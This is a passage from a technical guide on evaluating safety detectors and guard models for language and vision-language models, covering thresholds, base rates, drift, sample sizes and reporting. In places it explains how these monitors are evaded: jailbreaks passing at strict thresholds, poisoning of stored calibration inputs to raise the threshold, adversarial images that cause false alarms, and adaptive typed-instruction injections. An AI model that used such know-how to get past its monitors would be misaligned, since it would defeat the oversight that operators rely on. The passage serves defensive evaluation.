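The operator has to choose the threshold that determines whether an attack raises an alarm. AUROC is little help in choosing it because it averages over all thresholds, including those that would flag half of all harmless traffic. For example, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's response-profile detector had an AUROC of 0.987 with all its features and 0.947 with only the category features. But at a false-positive rate of 5%, the reduced version missed more than three times as many attacked images.

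Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found much larger gaps in detectors that use a language model's internal signals. They tested four such detectors on text, with four language models and twelve kinds of jailbreak. On Llama-3, a detector called MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on a jailbreak called SAA, but it caught only 0.2% of those attacks when the threshold was set for a 5% false-positive rate.

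Suppose, for example, that every attack gets the same score, which is higher than the scores of 92% of harmless inputs and lower than those of the other 8%. The AUROC is then 0.92, but a threshold that only 5% of harmless inputs exceed will catch no attacks. A small change in the threshold can therefore greatly change how many attacks are caught. On Llama-2, MTK detected 11.4% of SAA attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and 100% at a rate of 7.6%. With false positives limited to 1%, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve kinds, although their average AUROCs were as high as 0.962.

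Some guard models leave little room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a vision-language guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. Of its scores, 99.8% were at 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when false positives were limited to 1%. If more than 1% of harmless inputs share the top score with the attacks, no threshold can catch those attacks and stay within that limit.

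### Precision when attacks are rare

Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, depends on the base rate, which is the share of real traffic that is an attack. With $\pi$ as the base rate, TPR as the true-positive rate and FPR as the false-positive rate,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

The numerator is the share of all inputs that are attacks and raise an alarm. The second term in the denominator is the share of all inputs that are harmless but also raise an alarm.

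The full response-profile detector caught 92.85% of attacked images at a false-positive rate of 5%. In a test set where half the images are attacks, these rates give a precision of 94.9%. Suppose a service receives a million images a day and 100 of them are attacks. The detector catches about 93 attacks and wrongly flags about 50,000 harmless images, so only about one alarm in 540 is real.

The table compares the 5% setting with two stricter ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give a detection rate only for the 5% setting, so the detection rates for the stricter two are assumptions.

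| False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms a day | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.85% | 93 | 7 | 49,995 | 1 in 540 |
| 1% | 80% (assumed) | 80 | 20 | 9,999 | 1 in 126 |
| 0.1% | 60% (assumed) | 60 | 40 | 1,000 | 1 in 18 |

If a person needs 30 seconds to check an alarm, the first setting requires about 417 hours of review a day and the last about 9. Even the strictest setting produces mostly false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real at a detection rate of 60%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.006%, or 60 false alarms a day.

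The best setting depends on what a miss costs compared with a false alarm. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as content moderators, combines the two in one formula, where $\lambda$ is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm:

$$R=(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}+\pi\lambda\,(1-\text{TPR})$$

In the example, moving from the strictest setting to the loosest catches about 33 more attacks and adds about 49,000 false alarms. This reduces total harm only if a miss does at least 1,490 times as much harm as a false alarm. That might be true if an alarm only prompts the user to confirm an action, but it is much less likely if an alarm suspends an account.

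By the same formula, the best detector can change with conditions such as the share of content that is harmful. In *Safety-Flag*, OLMo-2-7B did best when at most 5% of content was harmful, and Qwen2.5-32B did best under most other conditions. The benchmark also applied temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's stated probabilities to match how often it is right. This improved every model's probabilities but changed no labels, so the numbers of misses and false alarms stayed the same.

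### Repeated attempts

These rates describe single inputs, but an attacker who fails can try again. If the detector catches a share $t$ of attacks and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss in $k$ attempts is $1-t^k$. For the response-profile detector and ten attempts, this is

$$1-0.9285^{10}\approx 52\%$$

At the assumed detection rate of 60%, the chance of missing at least one attempt is 99.4%. A detector with the strict threshold that spares harmless users will therefore almost certainly miss at least one attempt by a persistent attacker. If only half of the undetected attempts work on the VLM, the 52% falls to about 31%.

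In practice, one attacker's attempts are seldom independent. Resending the same image to a deterministic detector gains nothing, and similar attempts usually give an attacker a lower chance of getting through than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each alarm may do better than the formula predicts, as the adaptive pop-ups did against SnapGuard. Evaluators can measure this directly by giving each simulated attacker a fixed number of attempts and reporting the share who get through at least once.

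Failed attempts also trigger alarms, which an operator can count for each account. The next table shows what happens if the operator blocks an account after a certain number of alarms. It assumes that every user sends ten images, all errors are independent, and the detector has the rates from the first setting above.

| Operator blocks the account after | Harmless users blocked | Attackers with at least one miss before the block |
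|---|---|---|
| 1 alarm | 40.1% | 7.2% |
| 2 alarms | 8.6% | 13.8% |
| 3 alarms | 1.2% | 20.0% |
| No limit | 0% | 52.4% |

An operator who blocks users at their third alarm should count alarms only within a limited period. This rule blocks few harmless users at first and still cuts attackers' chances by more than half, but after 100 images each, 88% of harmless users would have three alarms. False alarms also cluster among certain users. A radiologist whose scans are unlike the detector's training images might trigger an alarm with nearly every upload. Attackers can also open new accounts to reset their alarm count.

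An operator therefore can't work out an account rule's error rate from the rate for single images. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance, had the same problem when it judged sequences of windows of machine data, because a threshold calibrated on separate windows missed its false-alarm target. Calibrating on whole machine histories brought it under the target. By analogy, an operator should set account rules using the complete histories of harmless accounts. Published tests of such rules for VLM detectors seem to be lacking.

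### Why the threshold drifts

A threshold that gives the right false-positive rate today can give a very different one next month. Suppose the scores of harmless inputs follow a bell curve and 5% of them exceed the threshold. Then every score, for attacks and harmless inputs alike, rises by half a standard deviation. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but 12.6% of harmless inputs now exceed the threshold. The relative increase is larger for stricter thresholds, with a false-positive rate of 1% rising to 3.4% and a rate of 0.1% rising to 0.48%.

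Updating the model whose activations a detector uses can change the detector's false-positive rate, even if the threshold stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to flag harmful text prompts and set their thresholds for a false-positive rate of 1%. They then replaced the language model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

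The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. Between two versions of the instruction-tuned model, the false-positive rate instead fell by about 95% and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUROC stayed at about 0.97. An operator who checked only the AUROC would have noticed neither change. Not every update is so disruptive, and four later training steps on two other models changed the false-positive rate by less than a quarter. The probes were text-only, but NEARSIDE and HiddenDetect also depend on a model's hidden states, so they probably have the same problem.

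New traffic can have the same effect even when the model stays the same. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real chatbot users, MTK's false-positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. GradSafe's reached 30.4% on one model.

Resetting the threshold on ToxicChat lowered MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average detection rate on Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the detection under the old threshold had come from flagging too many inputs of all kinds.

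Chance explains part of such deviations. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) randomly split one dataset 20 times, each time using 200 examples to set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate and 800 to test it. The measured rate varied from 2.38% to 8.62%. Tehabsim and colleagues allowed for this variation by comparing their results with an upper limit of about 9%, and most of the results still exceeded it.

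A wide safety margin doesn't solve the problem either. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set a text-similarity guardrail's threshold so high that it flagged none of 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On harmless replies to new kinds of request, the guardrail still flagged 15 of 192 for one model and 69 of 192 for the other. The high threshold also cut its detections for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1.

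The failure appears to be more serious for image-text inputs. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two VLMs to recognise requests that are dangerous only in a particular scene, such as asking how to serve food that the photograph shows to be spoiled. When they moved a probe and its threshold from one benchmark to another, more than half of the configurations missed the 5% target, and false-positive rates reached 79%. Resetting the threshold can't fix this, because the AUROC was also only 0.48 to 0.67, which means the probes could hardly rank the new inputs.

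### Fixing the threshold before the test

The evaluator should fix the threshold first and then measure both error rates on data that had no part in choosing it. For a false-positive budget $\alpha$, the threshold is the score that only a share $\alpha$ of the harmless calibration inputs exceed. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) follows this order for three published prompt-injection detectors. It sets each threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts and applies it unchanged to several new sets of attacks. A full test also needs new harmless inputs:

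1. Choose the false-positive budget from the expected base rate and the cost of an alarm.
2. Set the threshold on harmless inputs from the product's own traffic, using the same VLM version and image processing as the product.
3. Freeze the detector, the VLM and the threshold.
4. Measure the false-positive rate on harmless traffic from a later period, and the true-positive rate separately for each kind of attack.
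5. Repeat the measurement after every update to the VLM or the detector.

If both rates have moved in the same direction and the AUROC has hardly changed, a new threshold will probably help. If the AUROC has fallen too, the detector itself needs to be improved.

The calibration inputs have to come from independent users and occasions. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) makes this point about factory inspection, where images from one batch resemble each other and should count as a single unit. Likewise, fifty screenshots from one user in one afternoon are much weaker evidence than fifty from different users.

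Real traffic also contains some unlabelled attacks. If a million inputs include 100 attacks, the attacks hardly affect a threshold set to flag 5% of inputs, because about 50,000 inputs exceed it. At 0.1%, only about 1,000 inputs exceed the threshold and up to a tenth of them could be attacks, so people should check the highest-scoring inputs before the operator uses them for calibration.

Separate results for each kind of attack matter because improving detection of one can reduce detection of others. The MTK detector compares each prompt with a bank of harmless and malicious examples. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 malicious examples with ones resembling the SAA attack and reset the threshold, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven kinds fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA too, and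 average detection of the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

### Resetting the threshold

After an update, an operator can run stored harmless inputs through the new model and choose a new threshold from their scores, without any new labels. In Shire and Kim's tests on nine of the 18 comparisons, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%, against a target of 1%.

Attackers can then target the stored inputs. With 1,000 inputs and a budget of 1%, the new threshold depends on roughly the ten highest scores. Shire and Kim assumed an attacker who could replace ten of the stored inputs with high-scoring harmful prompts. This raised the threshold so much that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Operators should therefore restrict who can edit the stored set and have people review its highest-scoring items.

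A threshold that follows live traffic can miss most attacks when they become more common. For example, if attacks grow to 5% of traffic, a rule that always flags the top 1% of scores can catch at most a fifth of them. Shire and Kim tested a related method that keeps the threshold at the same rank in unlabelled traffic. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, it caught only 20.5% to 22.9% of them on one of the two datasets. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) proves more generally that monitors that must tolerate gradual harmless change must also tolerate harmful change that looks the same, and that their alarm rate stays on target while it happens.

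### False alarms caused on purpose

The retrained WARD detector flagged many harmless pop-ups without anyone trying to trigger false alarms, but attackers can also trigger them deliberately. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, a 2026 KDD paper, Shi, Yin and colleagues studied harmless images altered so that guard models would label them unsafe. In their scenario, an attacker publishes the images online, and the guard model then blocks requests from people who innocently use them.

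The attacker had full access to the guard model and could change each pixel value by at most 8 or 16 out of 255, but didn't know what users would ask about the image. The table gives the share of attempts that caused a false alarm at the limit of 16, with ten realistic requests written for each image. TextVQA and VQAv2 are collections of everyday photographs with questions about them.

| Guard model | TextVQA images | VQAv2 images |
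|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 82.8% | 84.3% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 79.2% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-Guard | 85.9% | 83.2% |
| ShieldVLM | 75.6% | 77.2% |

The paper's abstract gives the highest success rate as 84%, but its results give 85.9%. The attacker could also choose which category the alarm reported. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, 80.6% of attempts to produce the label "violent crimes" succeeded. This matters if an operator responds more severely to some categories than to others.

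The attack depends heavily on knowing the guard model. Images made for one of the four guard models triggered the others only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the models' different image encoders. An operator with a private guard model is therefore less exposed, unless that model shares an encoder with a public one. Compressing, blurring or smoothing the images helped only a little, reducing the success rate on Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78.4% to between 61.4% and 71.2% at the smaller pixel limit. The attacker had not prepared for these steps, and one who had might lose less.

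The test was also fairly small, with 100 images from each collection. The researchers kept only images that Llama Guard 3 Vision considered safe, and replaced any request that caused an alarm when paired with the unaltered image. This isolates the effect of the attack, but the near-zero false-positive rates on unaltered images therefore can't be used to estimate the rate on ordinary traffic. The claim that people wouldn't notice the changes is based on example pictures and an automated similarity measure, and wasn't tested on people. The study also didn't measure how many altered images would reach a real service.

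Even a few could matter to an operator with a strict threshold. Suppose that 2,000 of the million daily images in the earlier example are altered in this way and 80% of them cause false alarms. At an ordinary false-positive rate of 5%, the extra 1,600 alarms would add only about 3% to the usual 50,000. At 0.1%, they would more than double the usual 1,000. Account rules would make the harm worse. If the errors were independent, a harmless user who uploaded three such images would have about a 51% chance of reaching three alarms.

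A test plan should measure the false-positive rate on harmless images altered to trigger the detector separately from the rate on ordinary traffic. Evaluators can alter the images using the guard model's parameters, or a public model with the same encoder, then send them through the real product with questions they didn't use when altering the images. They should report how many requests and accounts were blocked. They should also repeat the test whenever developers retrain a detector to catch more attacks, because retraining may make false alarms easier to cause.

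## Choosing sample sizes and reporting the results

These tests give an evaluator a separate pair of error rates for each kind of attack and harmless input. Each rate is an estimate from a limited number of inputs, so the evaluator has to work out how many inputs it takes to support a claim, and then report the results in a form that an operator can base a decision on.

### What a test without errors can support

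Suppose a detector catches all 300 attacks in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, since a detector that misses one attack in 500 has a 55% chance of catching all 300. If the true miss rate is $p$ and the attacks are independent, the chance of no misses in $n$ attacks is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\text{so}\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

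No misses in 300 attacks therefore supports a miss rate under 1%, while no misses in 50 attacks supports only a rate under about 6%. No false alarms in 3,000 harmless inputs supports a false-positive rate under 0.1%.

A single miss in 300 attacks raises the bound to about 1.6%. With one miss, the evaluator would need 473 attacks to support a claim of "under 1%". Evaluators usually calculate these bounds with the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the miss rate at which the observed number of misses or fewer would occur only 5% of the time.

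A plan that allows no errors will also reject many good detectors. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.02% has only a 55% chance of processing 3,000 harmless inputs without a false alarm. With 10,000 inputs, the evaluator can allow four false alarms and still support the claim that the rate is under 0.1%, and the same detector passes about 95% of the time.

A clean result is much stronger evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, compares how likely a clean result is if the failure rate is $p$ and if it is half that:

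$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

With 520 trials and a $p$ of 1%, the ratio is 0.07, so a clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. With a $p$ of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, so a clean result barely helps to distinguish the two rates. Kaur applies this to harmful answers from language models, but the arithmetic is the same for a detector's misses.

Comparing two systems takes more data than setting a bound for one. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Testing two detectors on the same attacks usually takes fewer prompts, because an unusually hard set of attacks then affects both.

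These bounds apply only to inputs like those in the test. The miss rate on a kind of attack not in the test could be 100%.

### Repeated runs and shared templates

The formulas above assume that each result is independent, but evaluators often run the same page several times or make many attacks from one template. Such results tend to be alike, so they carry less information than their number suggests. The design effect measures this loss. With $m$ results per group and a correlation of $\rho$ between results in the same group, the design effect and the effective sample size are

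$$\text{DEFF}=1+(m-1)\rho\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}$$

The correlation is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between groups. In the AdaptiveVPI benchmark, Zhang and colleagues ran each of 180 pages three times, for a total of 540 runs. With an assumed correlation of 0.8,

$$\text{DEFF}=1+(3-1)\times0.8=2.6\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{540}{2.6}\approx208$$

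The effective size would be 540 if runs of the same page were unrelated and 180 if they always agreed. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect, so here they would be about 61% wider.

Even a modest correlation within groups can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the groups are large. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers from language models to each of 120 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. Its 2,400 answers therefore provided only as much information as about 407 independent ones.

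The effective sample size of one input can never exceed $1/\rho$, however many times it is repeated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimated this limit for language models that rated the same items repeatedly, and found values between 1.04 and 3.13. A hundred verdicts from one automated judge on the same input may therefore give no more information than one verdict from each of three independent judges.

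The 180 AdaptiveVPI pages also share six pop-up designs, which matters for claims about pop-ups in general. With 90 runs per design, a correlation of 0.1 between runs with the same design would reduce the effective sample size to about 55. The designs seem to differ. When Zhang and colleagues tested the pages on computer-use agents running on two other models, one design accounted for 69% of the failed attacks. Six designs are also too few for the usual statistical corrections, for which *GYROval* (2026) cites a minimum of about 50 groups.

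Counting runs instead of pages can make the upper bound on a false-positive rate much lower. In the benchmark's false-alarm test, no detector except DeAction raised an alarm in 60 runs on 20 harmless pages. For the other detectors, the upper bound is 4.9% if the runs are independent, but 13.9% if repeated runs on the same page always agree, because there are then only 20 independent results.

Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson method, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation. When errors are rare, a simpler option is to count each page once, as a miss if the detector missed it in any run. No misses on 180 independent pages would support a miss rate under about 1.7%, whereas treating all 540 runs as independent would give 0.6%. When errors are more common, evaluators can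 use the clustered standard errors that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes. These don't work for a test without errors, because the formula then gives a standard error of zero.

For adaptive attacks, the unit should be the whole search, so ten attempts by an attacker who learns from each count as one trial. Kaur also gives an example of mixed units from the published description of Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had an answer more harmful than a standard refusal, but it had collected five answers to each prompt. Readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 answers was harmful.

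### Choices to make before testing

An evaluator who makes choices after seeing the results can make a detector look better without changing it. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on pairs of web pages that differed only in whether they contained an injected instruction. One model, Claude Fable 5.1, refused to give a verdict on at least a quarter of the pages. On pages in HTML, its false-positive rate is 6.53% if refusals are left out and 23.57% if they are counted as alarms. The higher figure is right for a product that blocks a page whenever the detector refuses, but the evaluator should decide how to count refusals before seeing the results.

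The test inputs also need to be in the same format the product uses. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector that flagged 1.35% of harmless pages in HTML and 7.40% of the same pages in Markdown, a simpler text format.

Before the test, the evaluator should write down:

- the versions of the detector and the VLM, the image processing and the threshold
- what counts as an attack, an alarm and a miss, including how to count refusals and crashes
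- the number of inputs in each row, and which results belong to the same group
- the source models, and the attacker's knowledge and number of attempts
- the highest acceptable error rate in each row, and the decision that follows from each outcome

This plan should also include the rule for judging success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that results were more reliable when evaluators collected several "harmful" verdicts for each request instead of stopping at the first.

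*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a test protocol that sets its safety requirement in advance as an upper confidence bound. The protocol gives each claim a separate verdict, so a good result on one can't make up for a failure on another. Under the same rule, a developer couldn't use a low false-positive rate to excuse a failure on one kind of attack.

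### Keeping the unseen attacks unseen

Someone other than the detector's developers should choose the held-out attacks and run the test. NIST (2026) has started a programme that tests AI models on hidden data in a closed environment, which reduces the risk that developers have trained their models on the test data. The programme's first three tasks test VLMs in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A similar arrangement would suit safety detectors.

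Even if the attacks are hidden, a developer who can submit a detector as often as they like can get a perfect score by luck. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of catching all 300 attacks. If a developer submits 20 versions with that miss rate and their results are independent, the chance that at least one catches all 300 is 63%. Versions of one detector usually make similar mistakes, so the real chance is probably lower, but the test holder should still limit submissions and return only a verdict for each row.

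A set of attacks no longer tests how a detector handles unseen attacks once developers have changed the detector in response to the results, or once the attacks have become public. Developers can still use the set to check that later updates haven't made the detector worse, but the next approval needs new attacks, both fixed and adaptive.

A hidden set can also become too easy. To prepare for this, Chen and colleagues built a system that uses feedback from an agent to revise their benchmark's injections. Injections that had succeeded on a few percent of tasks reached an average success rate of 78.79% after revision. These injections targeted agents, not a detector.

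### Published reporting standards

VLM safety detectors appear to have no published reporting standard. The nearest equivalent is ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard for testing whether biometric systems, such as face recognition, can detect masks and other fakes. Under its definitions, quoted in *Biometric Presentation Attack Detection* (2019), testers calculate a miss rate for each "species" of attack, meaning fakes made by a common method, and a separate false-alarm rate for genuine users. Silicone masks and printed photographs would therefore have separate miss rates.

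Researchers don't always report results this way. *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks* (2020) combined different attacks to measure robustness across a wide range of them, but chose its threshold on separate validation data. *FD-MAD* (2026), a study of manipulated face images, reports false alarm rates at the thresholds where the detector misses 1% and 20% of attacks. This is useful for comparing detectors, but an operator who has already fixed a threshold needs both error rates at that threshold.

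Guidance for AI evaluations covers other parts of the problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to record every change to their procedure, the reason for it and its effect. That document excludes safeguard testing and the interpretation of results. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* does cover adaptive attacks, but a defence could pass its checklist and still be useless.

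Kaur's proposed template is the most detailed on statistics. Kaur asks evaluators to report exact counts, the unit of each trial, the number of repeats, their correlation and a confidence bound, along with how often the attack method succeeds against a system known to be vulnerable and against one known to be acceptable. A failed attack is much more informative if the method beats 90% of weak detectors and 10% of strong ones than if it beats 90% and 85%. Kaur acknowledges that the rate for acceptable systems is hard to estimate in practice. In a preliminary review of nine reports on leading AI models, Kaur found only one result with both an exact number of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials.

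A detector report could combine the biometric standard's separate error rates, Kaur's counts and bounds, and STREAM's practice of stating in advance what would change the conclusion.

### A complete plan with invented results

The following example and all its numbers are invented. A shopping site wants to add a detector to its assistant, a VLM agent that reads product pages and can place orders. Dishonest sellers might use their product photos to make the assistant order the wrong item. The evaluator sets one detector threshold using separate harmless traffic and keeps it for the whole test.

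The fixed attacks include only those that make the assistant order the wrong item when it has no detector, so every attack without an alarm is a real miss. Each attack uses a different product and template. An adaptive trial is a search of up to ten attempts, and the attacker succeeds if the assistant places the order before any alarm. The evaluator sets these limits in advance:

| Inputs | Number | Upper bound must be below | Most errors allowed |
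|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless traffic | 10,000 | 0.1% | 4 |
| Harmless inputs in each other set | 3,000 | 0.5% | 8 |
| Fixed attacks in each row | 300 | 5% | 8 |
| Adaptive searches in each row | 100 | 20% | 13 |

The limit for ordinary traffic is the strictest because real attacks are rare. In the adaptive rows, the harmless inputs are images that an attacker has altered to cause false alarms, and the limit is also 20%.

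The detector has to pass every row, so adding rows doesn't make a bad detector more likely to be approved. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to make each row stricter as the number of rows grows. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) also advises against such strict corrections in safety tests, because they can hide real risks. But adding rows does make a good detector more likely to fail by chance. If results are independent, a detector that misses 1% of attacks passes all six fixed-attack rows about 98% of the time, but one that misses 2% passes them all less than 40% of the time. Testing more attacks per row would reduce these chance failures.

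The evaluator and the operator also agree on the decision rule. They will deploy the detector if every row passes. If the only failures are missed attacks, they will deploy it but prevent the assistant from placing orders. They will reject it if it fails any false-positive limit, since removing the ordering function wouldn't reduce false alarms.

The results are as follows, with 95% upper bounds in brackets:

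| Test | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | Not applicable | 2 of 10,000 (0.06%) | Pass |
| Held-out dataset | 5 of 300 (3.5%) | 4 of 3,000 (0.30%) | Pass |
| Held-out attack kind: perturbations | 6 of 300 (3.9%) | 3 of 3,000 (0.26%) | Pass |
| Held-out attack kind: typed instructions | 108 of 300 (41%) | 5 of 3,000 (0.35%) | **Fail** |
| Source model with the same image encoder | 7 of 300 (4.3%) | 6 of 3,000 (0.39%) | Pass |
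| Source model with the same language model | 3 of 300 (2.6%) | Same harmless inputs | Pass |
| Source model with neither in common | 2 of 300 (2.1%) | Same harmless inputs | Pass |
| Adaptive perturbations | 12 of 100 (19%) | 9 of 100 (15%) | Pass |
| Adaptive typed instructions | 71 of 100 (78%) | 11 of 100 (18%) | **Fail** |

Across the six fixed-attack rows, the detector catches 92.7% of attacks on average, but it misses 36% of typed instructions, compared with 1.5% of the other attacks. Typed instructions are also among the easiest attacks to make, so real sellers might use little else.

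Published averages hide similar differences. In the transfer tests by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM succeeded 27.7% of the time on average, although it almost always fooled its source model and rarely fooled a vision transformer. In AdaptiveVPI, adaptive attacks compromised browser-use agents protected by DeAction in 74.1% of runs. The rate was 43.3% on pages that asked for permission to access an account, so it averaged about 89.5% on the sign-in and download attacks.

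Under the agreed rule, the shopping site deploys the detector but lets the assistant only describe products, not place orders. A typed instruction could still make the assistant give a customer false information, so the evaluator should test for that before release.

The decision would have stayed open if, for example, the held-out dataset row had shown 12 misses in 300. The true miss rate could then plausibly have been anywhere from about 2% to 6%, which is either below or above the 5% limit. In that case, the evaluator should test a fixed number of new attacks, agreed in advance, because adding attacks until the row passes would make the stated confidence level wrong.
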